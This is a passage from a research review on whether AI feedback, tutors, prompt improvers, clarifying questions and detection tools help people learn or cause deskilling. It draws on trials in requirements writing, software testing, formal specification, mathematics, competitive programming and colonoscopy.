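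Results after longer delays are mixed, so delay alone doesn't explain why some trials find gains and others losses. Contractor and Reyes found a slightly smaller advantage after a week, but the decline wasn't significant. Kazemitabaar's beginners were level with the control group at first and 0.41 ahead a week later on a test of modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

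In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real. Participants first gave their own verdict, then discussed it with an AI that argued against incorrect verdicts. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the conversations. After each session, participants judged new items without AI, and their accuracy on these items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

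These results don't clearly show that skill declined over the month. All the participants used the AI, so without a comparison group the study can't rule out boredom or harder items as the reason scores fell. Each test also had only four new items per person. Participants judged items before each conversation too, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly, as it should have if they had lost the ability to spot false news. They may have been tired after the conversations, or less willing to check carefully once the AI was taken away.

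The study suggests that asking people for their own judgement first isn't enough to teach them. The AI still supplied the evidence and argued for the verdict, so people could accept a correction without learning how to find the next fault themselves. This fits with Trattner's health-claims study, in which showing evidence first was no better than giving the answer first.

### Critique of people's own work

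Very few trials have had AI only critique what learners had already written and then tested the learners alone. In the trials by Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Cruces and colleagues, the AI helped people produce an answer, as did plain GPT-4 in the Turkish trial. Contractor and Reyes allowed every kind of use, and the classroom trials mixed explanations, practice and feedback.

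Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, came close to this kind of experiment. They studied 885 college students training to tutor children, across seven short online lessons. In one lesson, trainees read about a pupil who had made a mistake, then wrote what they would say to the pupil. One trainee wrote, "Aaron, I see you made a mistake in the first step". The AI advised against mentioning the mistake so directly and suggested inviting the pupil to look at the step together. Trainees then wrote a response to a similar situation without feedback.

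Lessons usually offered this critique at random, but trainees chose whether to use it. Everyone also received ordinary corrective feedback later in the lesson. Those who used the AI critique scored 0.10 higher on the final test than everyone else. After adjusting for differences between people who ask for feedback and those who don't, Thomas and colleagues found significant benefits of 0.28 and 0.33 in two of the seven lessons.

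The adjustment can only account for differences that the software recorded, such as time spent and the length of answers. For some lessons, the researchers also offered the critique to everybody for a while, which made the groups less comparable. In the lesson on reacting to errors, trainees with no access averaged 73%, compared with 64% for those who used the critique and 56% for those who had access but didn't use it. Having access to a critique they never used is unlikely to have lowered trainees' scores by 17 points, so those groups must have differed from the start. The critique may well have helped a little, but the trial doesn't show this clearly.

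Dai and colleagues (2025), whose work Contractor and Reyes summarise, tested AI feedback on physics homework in two experiments with 349 Chinese high-school students. After five weeks, the effects on an unaided exam ranged from 0.03 to 0.21, and none was significant. Part of the help was recommended problems with hints, so this wasn't a pure test of critique either.

Fan reports a much larger benefit from a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy and an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 on most of the qualities measured. This result is more relevant than a mathematics score because an empathic message, like an instruction, succeeds only if it works for its reader. But a few general habits, such as acknowledging what the other person feels, may be enough to improve most empathic messages, whereas finding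 the requirement missing from a particular instruction takes knowledge of the subject.

Critique can also fail because people don't act on it. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan also describes, 329 students received direct advice on what to change, reflective questions, or both. The odds of revising were about three times as high with direct advice as with reflective questions alone. The combination led to the most revisions, in 27.5% of cases compared with 12.1%. These figures cover revisions and not later work, but they suggest that a hint for beginners may need to include a description of the fault as well as a question about it.

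Experience may affect how much people learn from AI help with text that resembles a specification. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which lawyers used an AI assistant to draft patent documents, which must define an invention precisely enough for others to tell what the patent covers. Senior lawyers later did better without the assistant, but junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers may have learned more because they could judge which of the AI's choices were good. If so, the people who most need to learn how to specify things are the least able to learn it from reading an AI's drafts.

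To decide what to specify, a person first has to find out what somebody wants. Students in eight of the classes in Li and colleagues' trial practised something like this by talking to AI-simulated clients or organisations to draw out the information they needed. A student who forgot to ask about a deadline would presumably have had to work without knowing it. But the average class combined three kinds of AI activity, and the trial was too small to measure the effect of any one of them.

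## Experiments on writing requirements with machine feedback

Few researchers have had a machine critique people's requirements and then asked the same people to write new ones alone. The most direct test is the ROPE trial by Ma and colleagues, which involved 30 people with little experience of writing prompts. ROPE stands for requirement-oriented prompt engineering, the idea that people should focus on stating what they need and leave the phrasing to software.

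### Forty minutes with a requirements tutor

Before and after training, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce two existing applications, a game and a chat assistant. They could play the game and read some of the assistant's conversations, but had to work out the requirements themselves. The applications changed between the two tests, so someone who began with tic-tac-toe and a travel adviser might end with Connect 4 and an assistant for planning outlines.

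The training lasted 40 minutes and used two further applications, Tetris and an email proofreader. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to a GPT-4o tutor. They typed requirements into a chat, and the tutor compared each requirement with an expert's list and responded to the most serious fault. Someone who forgot that the game displays a title might get the question "What's on top of the board?", while someone who swapped the rows and columns got a suggestion to check the board's dimensions. The tutor could also build a faulty game from a faulty requirement. A person who wrote only "use keys to move pieces" might see Tetris pieces travel upwards, because the requirement didn't rule that out. Once participants got a requirement right, the tutor showed them the expert's wording.

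The other half watched a 20-minute video about prompting and then practised on the same two applications with ChatGPT. This is roughly how people learn to write prompts now.

Each prompt received two scores: the share of the expert's requirements that it stated correctly, and the share of the required features that appeared in what GPT-4o produced from it. The overall score is their average. Nobody had the tutor during either test.

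| | Requirements tutor | Standard lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Score after training | 40.9% | 25.5% |
| Time spent on the final test | 19 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average length of final prompts | 796 characters | 458 characters |

The tutored group gained 18.4 points more than the other group. That is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of its scores before training, and several times the average effect of automated feedback on essays. But the best score after training was 63%, while experts in a pilot study got full marks.

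Most of the improvement came from remembering more requirements. In the tutored group, omission errors fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while commission errors rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. The rise is only a minor concern, since people who state more requirements have more chances to get one wrong. Commission errors were so rare to begin with that the trial couldn't have shown much improvement in precision.

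The tutored group also seems to have got better at finding faults, which is the skill a critique tool is most likely to replace. After writing the final prompt for the chat assistant, participants could try it in ChatGPT and revise it. Of the 15 people who had taken the standard lesson, only two changed a requirement; eight made superficial edits, such as to wording or grammar, and five changed nothing. In the tutored group, eight people changed requirements, five with complete success. They could see ChatGPT's output but had no tutor to tell them what was wrong with it.

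### What the gain might consist of

The groups differed in more than whether they received critique. The tutored group spent all 40 minutes on requirements, while the video also covered topics like giving the AI a persona. The tutor also showed people expert requirements, and someone might learn a good deal from reading those without any critique of their own attempts. A third group that studied the expert requirements for 40 minutes would show how much the critique added.

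The tutored group also worked longer on the final test and wrote much more. Tutoring may have taught them to do this, since people who know that details matter will spend time looking for them. But the difference could also partly reflect morale. Several people in the other group found practice with ChatGPT frustrating because its answers changed unpredictably, and they may have started the final test less willing to make an effort. Requiring everyone to use the full time would help separate skill from persistence.

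Another explanation is that people learned what the markers were looking for. After working through Tetris, they knew that an expert's list contains things like the size of the board and the text of each message, and the final test used lists of the same kind. The 12.7-point improvement in GPT-4o's output is some evidence against this explanation, but it isn't independent because the markers checked the output for the same features.

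The trial's design can't rule out these alternatives, but they would have to account for a very large difference between the groups.

The final test came straight after training, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. In the invented example, both Boris and Carla would have done well on that test. Forty minutes is also too short for people to start relying on a tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens after months of constant critique.

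The tutor relies on an expert's list for comparison, which limits where people could use it. When Ma and colleagues checked a sample of its responses, 88.6% were right, counting the times when it correctly stayed silent. That accuracy depended on the list. The support manager's inbox has no such list, so a tutor like this suits training exercises better than everyday work. The trial also left out mismatches, since the researchers supplied the goals.

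Feedback alone may not be enough, either. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which beginning programmers may not have improved at prompting in 75 minutes, even though they saw test cases and the code their prompts produced. Their explanation is that a very poor prompt produces output too far from the goal to show what needs fixing. The tutor avoided this problem by responding to one requirement at a time.

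### Prompt improvers

Software can also rewrite a prompt without teaching the user anything. Ma and colleagues ran all the participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that adds structure, a role for the AI and clearer phrasing. The group that had taken the standard lesson finished 7.3 points above its original score with the tool's help, while the tutored group had gained 19.1 points without it.

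Prompt Maker halved commission errors, from 0.6 to 0.3 per person, but reduced omission errors only from 4.4 to 3.9. Training had nearly the opposite effect. This fits the calculator argument, which holds better for wording than for missing requirements. The tool sometimes added a message for a tied game, which most games of this kind need. It did not add "cross out the winning cells" to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it, and there was no reason it should have.

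Some of its guesses also made the prompts worse. Five people had asked for a list lettered A, B, C, and the tool changed four of these to numbered lists. When two people described their game as "interactive", the tool added instructions to build a web application, which GPT-4o then did badly. A beginner might well accept such a change because the new prompt looks more professional.

Prompt Maker was already a simple tool at the time of the trial, and a current model would probably add more of the common requirements. But better models don't necessarily make the skill less useful. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o, the tutored group's gain grew from 19 to 23 points because the model carried out more of what people had asked for. Across all prompts, more omissions meant worse output. The number of commission errors made almost no difference,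 but these errors were rare, so this doesn't show that they are harmless.

### Test reports on a new application

Software testers write something close to requirements. A test case lists the steps to take and the expected result, and another person must be able to repeat it. In *More than a Judge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 20 testers from a Chinese platform where companies hire people to test their software.

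AI agents checked the testers' reports for writing faults, such as ambiguous wording and missing expected results, and compared the test cases with the application's requirements document to find untested functions. All 20 people first tested a management system. Ten then received feedback, revised their reports and moved on to a shopping site. The other ten tested the shopping site before receiving any feedback. The two groups' reports on the management system were about equally clear, scoring 82.82 and 83.01.

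| First reports on the shopping site | Earlier feedback | No feedback yet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, all testers | 87.54 | 79.03 | 8.51 |
| Clarity, without tester 18 | 87.54 | 83.24 | 4.30 |
| Coverage, all testers | 90.00 | 93.44 | −3.44 |
| Coverage, without tester 10 | 94.10 | 93.44 | 0.66 |

The testers with earlier feedback wrote more clearly but covered no more of the requirements. Excluding tester 18 in the comparison group, who scored only 41.13 for clarity, halves the difference in clarity. Wang and colleagues recalculated coverage without tester 10, a very weak member of the feedback group, but did not recalculate clarity without tester 18. With both testers excluded from both comparisons, average coverage is 94.10 in each group and the clarity gap is 5.19.

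Dropping only the weakest member of one group isn't entirely fair, because it also makes that group look stronger at the start. The feedback group also had an unusual member, tester 9, whose clarity score rose from 59.85 on the first application to 90.98 on the second, by far the largest improvement in either group. Without testers 9 and 18, the groups start almost level, at 85.4 and 85.1, and finish 3.9 points apart. Tester 9 may have learned a great deal from the feedback, but a result that changes this much with one or two people needs a larger study.

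The same agents gave the feedback and scored the reports. In earlier work, their scores agreed well with the average ratings of six experts, but the people who wrote those reports hadn't been coached on the agents' checklist. A test case can earn 32 points for its writing, of which five are for numbering the steps and only two for stating the expected results properly. A tester could gain more points by learning to number steps than by learning to say what the software should do, which is the part that most resembles a requirement. Independent readers who tried to repeat the tests would give a better measure.

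We also can't be sure that people worked unaided, because 16 of the 17 testers who completed a questionnaire had used other AI tools during the study, mostly for small parts of the work. The feedback group had spent an extra round revising its first reports, while the comparison group went straight to the shopping site. Some of the feedback group's advantage could come from that practice.

Feedback reduced omissions but did not improve wording in the ROPE trial, while the opposite happened here. The simplest explanation is that each group improved where it had room to. Ma and colleagues' beginners left out most of the requirements but made few other errors. Wang and colleagues' testers already covered over 90% of the shopping site's requirements, perhaps because online shops are familiar, but many of them wrote unclearly.

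The form of the feedback may also matter. The ROPE tutor usually hinted at a gap and left people to find it, while the testing agents listed the functions that a report had missed. A list helps with the current report, but the next application has different functions. Tester 10 covered 11% of the requirements for the management system before feedback and 74% after, then 53% on the shopping site and 47% on a third application. According to Wang and colleagues, this tester kept treating a group of related functions as one.

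By the third application, everyone had received feedback. Average clarity was about five points higher than on the first application, and average coverage was about seven points higher. But no comparison group was left, so practice or an easier application could explain both increases.

A longer study could usefully follow engineers whose companies run a requirements checker on every document. A company introducing a checker like Smella could count the vague phrases in each engineer's first drafts before and after its introduction, including some drafts that the engineers knew would never be run through the checker.

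### Checking examples instead of prose

People can also specify a result by giving examples of it. *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2019) describes Examplar, a tool that checks students' understanding of an assignment before they write the program. Students write examples of what the program should return, and Examplar runs these against programs the teacher has prepared. Some of these programs are correct, and others contain a misunderstanding that students are likely to have.

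Suppose the assignment is to find the median, the middle value of a list of numbers. A student writes that the median of 1 is 1, that the median of 1, 2, 3 is 2, and that the median of 2, 4, 3, 1 is 2.5. All three examples are correct, but they are also correct for the mean, so a student who had confused the two could write them without noticing the mistake. Examplar accepts the examples and reports that they failed to catch some of the wrong programs. Adding the list 1, 2, 6 would catch a program that computes the mean, because the list's median is 2 and its mean is 3.

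In Lahiri's terms, Examplar tests whether a set of examples is both sound and complete. It also detects when students' examples require more than the assignment does. If the assignment doesn't mention empty lists, a correct program might return 0 or report an error, so Examplar includes a program that does each and rejects any example that requires one particular result.

Examplar shows students that an example is wrong but not what the correct program returned. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi designed it this way so that students would go back to the assignment and work out the correction themselves instead of guessing until the tool gave them the answer.

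They introduced it in a course at Brown University in 2018 and compared the results on unchanged assignments with the previous year's. The share of students' final test suites that rejected a correct program or failed to run fell from 30.3% to 6.7%. The share that accepted some correct programs but rejected others, usually because they demanded something the assignment had left open, fell from 14.4% to 1.1%. The suites caught about as many faulty programs as before. The share of students' own programs that were correct rose from 63.2% to 68.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

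These results all measure how students performed with the tool's help. Students had Examplar until they handed in their work, and it ran the same correct programs as the final grader, so anyone who kept revising until it accepted their examples would pass that part of the grading. Two assignments didn't suit the tool, and on the assignments without it, staff noticed more of the kind of question they thought Examplar could have answered. That could mean students hadn't learned to check their understanding alone, or equally that those assignments were harder to understand.

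The tool did at least get students to write examples. Using it was optional after the first assignment, but nearly everyone continued, and the class ran its checks 26,211 times. On one assignment, however, the share of correct programs fell from 77.6% to 62.9%. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi suspect that students spent too long on their examples, but the students also had only half as much time for that assignment as the previous year's class.

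*Will Students Write Tests Early Without Coercion?* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2020) examined whether students would write examples before the program rather than afterwards. The researchers built the feedback into the editor and hid the program file behind a button. Most of the roughly 60 students wrote moderately thorough examples before they did most of their programming. This is encouraging because students in earlier research often skipped the step. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't attribute the habit to the tool, and we don't know whether students kept it up in an ordinary editor.

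How much students learn from Examplar probably depends on the wrong programs they are asked to catch. If these contain mistakes that nobody would make, catching them proves little. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024) describes building them from students' real misunderstandings, so that a missed program points to the idea the student misunderstood. The paper also distinguishes examples, which explore what the problem is, from tests, which may look for unusual cases in which a finished program fails.

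The same exercise would work for the support inbox. A trainer could prepare one agent that follows the company's policy and several that follow plausible misreadings, such as escalating every email that contains the word "urgent". New managers would choose a few emails, say what should happen to each, and see which of the wrong agents their examples caught. To catch the agent that looks for "urgent", they would need an urgent email that doesn't contain the word, and thinking of one is good practice for writing the rule.

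Examples work less well when several results are acceptable. *Reading Between the Lines* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2021) points out that a graph can have two shortest paths between the same points. If a map has two equally short routes, an example that names one would wrongly exclude the other. Many requirements for AI agents also allow several results. For example, there are many good replies to an angry customer.

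### Formal specifications with a hidden answer

A formal specification states requirements in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that software can check it. This makes the wording unambiguous but doesn't guarantee that it states the right requirement. *Sharing and Learning Alloy on the Web* (Macedo, Cunha and colleagues, 2019) presents Alloy4Fun, a website where students translate plain-English requirements into Alloy, a formal specification language. The site compares each attempt with a teacher's hidden version and, if the two differ, shows a case that one allows and the other rules out.

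In one exercise, learners have to specify that only students can be enrolled in courses. They can easily write the reverse by mistake, that every student is enrolled in a course, which allows a professor who isn't a student to enrol. A learner who sees a picture of such a professor can tell that something is wrong but still has to find the error in the formula.

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) counted 161 logically different wrong versions of this requirement that students had written on the site, and 312 of another, "a professor cannot teach colleagues". Many students took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, while the hidden answer meant professors who teach a course together. Cunha and Macedo argue that the hidden answer's reading is the reasonable one, because the students' reading would stop professors who are also students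 from enrolling in anything. Working that out is useful practice. But the requirement was also vague, and a tool that accepts only one reading can only mark the other one wrong. In ordinary work, it might be better to ask whoever wrote the requirement what they meant.

Macedo and colleagues tested the site in two Portuguese courses with 22 and 156 students. Nearly all the students used it at least once, though it was optional. The researchers did not measure whether students then wrote better specifications without the site. Because the site stores every attempt, someone could compare students' first attempts on later exercises with their first attempts on earlier ones, as Palermo and Wilson did with essays.

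*CAFÉ, an automated feedback tool to approach Formal Methods* (Brieven, Labrahimi Kasdaoui and Donnet, 2026) describes a platform used at the University of Liège to teach loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a step. For a program that looks for the largest number in a list, the invariant is that it has stored the largest number seen so far. Students start by filling in the blanks in a diagram of the loop, and CAFÉ checks their answers against rules that a teacher has set. For example, one blank may have to contain whatever the student wrote in another, plus one. Students can therefore choose their own variable names and still get precise feedback. They may submit each exercise up to three times in two days.

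The evidence on learning is thin. Brieven and colleagues report that students in a later course who drew better diagrams also wrote better formal invariants. Both grades came from the same project, so the correlation may only show that stronger students did better on both parts. The analysis also doesn't compare students who had practised with CAFÉ to those who hadn't.

Students using the diagram also don't have to work out what to state, because its blanks show them. If they leave out the upper limit of a range, they see an empty box. This is a good way to prevent omissions, but to find out whether students have learned what a specification needs, a teacher would have to ask them to write one without the diagram.

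### Letting an AI draft the specification

Students might also learn from a draft written by an AI, or just submit it. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT with computer science students in Luxembourg who had spent seven weeks on the B-method. A B-method specification describes a system's possible states, the operations that change them and the properties that must always hold. Each student wrote one specification alone and later a second, of similar difficulty, with ChatGPT.

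| | Students | Average score alone | Average score with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 77.92% | 59.78% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.33% | 70.88% |

ChatGPT did not improve the average in either year. But the groups were tiny, and no students wrote the second specification without AI, so the average could have fallen because the second exercise was harder. The free version of ChatGPT also changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 between the two years, and current models are far better than either. The result mainly shows what those models could do with an uncommon language.

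Students who wrote good specifications tended to find ChatGPT helpful for identifying which operations the system needed, but not for writing them down. Students who relied on it less also scored higher. Copying its answers may have lowered scores, or students who understood the B-method may have seen that the answers were wrong and relied on it less. Capozucca and colleagues did not test anyone without ChatGPT afterwards, so the study measures how ChatGPT helped students, not what they learned. They point out that once an AI can write correct B specifications, teachers will no longer be able to use the correctness of students' work to judge what they have learned.

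An AI can instead draft cases for checking a person's specification. Cunha and Macedo gave GPT-5 requirements in plain English and asked for situations that should and should not be allowed. For the rule about enrolment, one case was a professor who was enrolled in two courses but was not a student. A specification that permits this is wrong. GPT-5's cases caught many of the mistakes that students had made on Alloy4Fun, but not necessarily all of them. Some students had wrongly specified that no professor can be enrolled, when a professor may also be a student. That specification passed both of the cases that Cunha and Macedo give as examples.

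Cases like these may be better for learning than a finished draft, because the author still has to decide whether each one should be allowed. A manager who can't read Alloy can still judge whether an email from a customer threatening to cancel should reach the engineer. But if GPT-5 misinterprets the requirement, its cases will contain the same error, and an author who accepts them without checking gains nothing. Cunha and Macedo evaluated the cases on stored attempts, so it remains untested whether people write better specifications after judging a few dozen of them.

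### AI that asks questions

An assistant can ask about an unclear request instead of guessing. The question "Which emails count as urgent?" points out the missing definition and leaves the manager to supply it. Clarifying questions therefore seem like an ideal form of critique, particularly for mismatches.

Clarifying questions seem to make people check a model's response less carefully. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), some participants received a language model's response directly, and others first answered two clarifying questions. Those who answered questions felt that the response matched their wishes better and were more satisfied with it. They also spent less time reviewing it, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted it as it was, even when it violated one of their needs. They were especially likely to accept a violation closely related to a question they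 had answered, and less likely to mention it when they asked for changes.

This makes sense if people assume that a topic they have discussed is settled. A manager who has just explained what "urgent" means has little reason to check whether the agent applied the definition. The same problem arises when a wording checker shows no warnings, except that here the manager's own answer reassures them. *Is That Clear?* tested how people review a response, not how they write later requests, so it doesn't show whether the questions teach them to be clearer.

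People might learn to specify things well from an assistant's questions if it asks much the same ones every time. Someone who has been asked ten times who should receive an email may start to name the recipient in the request. But people also have little reason to bother if the assistant always asks, as the offloading account suggests. Researchers could have people give instructions to such an assistant for two weeks, then ask them to write instructions for a colleague who can't reply. If they had learned from the questions, their instructions would contain the details the assistant used to ask for.

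The questions can only teach people about gaps that the AI detects. Ma and colleagues warn that a model with a strong default may miss the need to ask. Told to build Connect 4, it will draw circles without asking whether the user wanted crosses. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), a test of language models as requirements interviewers, found that they mostly used broader questions to probe for new requirements. They seldom asked people to clarify what they had already said, and those questions uncovered less than the broader ones. Having the models reason step by step before each question made both kinds more effective.

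The quality of the answers matters just as much. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tested six models on software projects with three kinds of user: an expert who gave detailed answers, one who stayed vague and one whose requirements changed along the way. One model's score for matching the requirements was 0.842 with the expert, 0.681 with the vague user and 0.659 with the user whose requirements changed. The models therefore did worst with the people who most needed help to say what they wanted. Even a good question like "Which emails count as urgent?" doesn't help if the manager answers "the important ones", because the assistant still has no way to tell which emails to send.

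## Long-run records of AI use and people's judgement of their own skill

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or weeks, which may be too short for people to start relying on a tool or to lose a skill they already have. Some online platforms and hospitals keep records that go back years, but none of these records cover people writing specifications, and researchers can't easily use them to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same years.

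### Study time and retention in mathematics

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that adapts to what each student knows. Four of the paper's five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. The study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. It is much harder to get a chatbot to do a graph problem, because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students use AI to skip the work, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

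In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, relative time on word problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students over the eleven quarters after the release. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change. On college placement tests, students also answered word problems faster than before when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

Working faster doesn't necessarily mean learning less, so Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with retention questions from the placement test. The software normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, but it picks one in every 30 at random, and these random questions are safer to compare over time. Supervised tests between mid-2020 and the end of 2025 (22 quarters) provided 6,698 answers to them. Over eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25%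 relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%).

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so scores fell by much less than 25 percentage points. Students who would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right would now get about 53%. The interval around that estimate runs from about 46% to just under 60%.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that a change in the curriculum or the students couldn't explain why results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. The rise is good evidence that students use AI when they can, but it doesn't explain why the supervised results fell. Losing schooling during the pandemic might have made students worse at word problems, and using AI would have hidden this in unsupervised tests.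 The retention data begin in mid-2020, so they can't be compared with a period before the pandemic.

Rismanchian and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not observe AI use directly. The study times and the retention answers come from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later forgot the material.

Word problems are closer to specification than most school mathematics, because the student has to turn a description into an exact equation. But a chatbot that solves the problem does the whole task for the student, as plain GPT-4 did in the Turkish trial. The fall in retention is therefore weak evidence about tools that only criticise a student's own attempt.

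### Practice habits of competitive programmers

The same AI tool might help some people practise and let others avoid practising. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for signs of both among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't prevent people from using AI, but some of its users also reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams work under supervision without AI, or of a similar contest for school students.

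The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked in practice records for a pattern that AI use might leave: solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem, and retrying less often within half an hour of a failure. Someone who submits AI-written solutions would probably leave this pattern, but so might someone who thinks for longer before submitting.

Among users who had not reached either final, those with a stronger pattern gained less in the site's skill rating after ChatGPT's release. Each standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. The relationship was not significant among finalists. But among ICPC finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those who shifted more towards the pattern did slightly better in the finals. Their teams solved an average of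 4.8 problems, and each standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.16 more.

Yao suggests that people who let AI do their practice tend to fail the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI. The finalists would then be people who use AI to get more out of their own practice. If so, people with very different skills can have identical practice records, and only a test without AI would distinguish them.

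However, Yao does not claim to have measured a causal effect of AI. Practice habits did not change abruptly when either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT was released. The difference in first-attempt success between newer and older users was largest on harder problems, where AI was least likely to supply a correct answer. Users who joined just before the AI tools were released looked the same as later entrants at the same stage of their careers.

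The contrast between finalists and other users is also not robust. When Yao included less active users, finalists with a stronger pattern gained significantly less, like other users. Finalists often have coaches and carefully chosen exercises, which could weaken the link between practice habits and ratings even if qualifying rounds screened nobody out. The positive result in the finals depends on 67 people who started in the AI era, and within that group alone it is just short of significance (p = 0.055).

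Yao cites two other records with more encouraging results. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced a human opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. An outage like this is a natural test of unaided work, but the workers had also gained experience in the meantime, and faster chats aren't necessarily better.

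### Doctors with an AI that flags polyps

The closest long-run comparison to a critique tool comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool marks possible adenomas on the video. The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether each mark is right and removes the growths. A wording checker that underlines "urgent" does a similar job. In both cases, people may get worse at noticing problems for themselves.

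Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

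Which doctors got the AI, and when, was not random, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

Workload is harder to rule out, because busier doctors might have searched less carefully with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The second figure omits the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, so the increase may have been larger.

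The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Those centres may have relied on the AI more, or their detection rates may have been unusually high that autumn and then returned to normal. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after results like this one as signals that need further testing. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues similarly describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

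Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths shift their attention to other parts of the job, perhaps to getting a complete view of the bowel. This is sensible while the AI is on but harmful if they keep doing it when it is off.

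*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was taken away altogether. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

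| Examinations without AI | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Neither Norwegian group showed a significant lasting change. While the AI was on, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients, a significant increase. Their later odds ratio, which takes account of which doctor performed each examination, was 1.03, or almost no change. Their later detection rate of 36.3% overstates any lasting gain, because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed few of the later examinations, which raised the average. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but did not clearly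 learn to find more without it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may wear off once the AI is removed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors might have improved over those months without it, so a flat result could hide some lost learning.

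Two other studies also found no decline. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI held up over three years and improved among those who were already good at it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better examinations later, but the study included only six people. These studies make a general loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone would suggest, but they don't rule out a loss among people who alternate between working with and without a tool.

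Budzyń and colleagues note that if doctors search less carefully on AI-free days, comparing those days with AI days exaggerates how much the AI helps. A company that switched a wording checker on and off and compared the drafts could overestimate the checker's benefit in the same way. It would learn more by choosing at random which teams get the checker first, then comparing unaided drafts from both groups in the same months. Using the same months would also account for seasonal changes and busy periods that affect every team.

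### Whether people notice a loss

People often get no sign that they have missed something. A doctor who overlooks a growth sees what looks like a normal examination, and a manager who omits a requirement sees an instruction that reads well. When someone is using a tool, the quality of the finished work can also give a misleading impression of their own skill.

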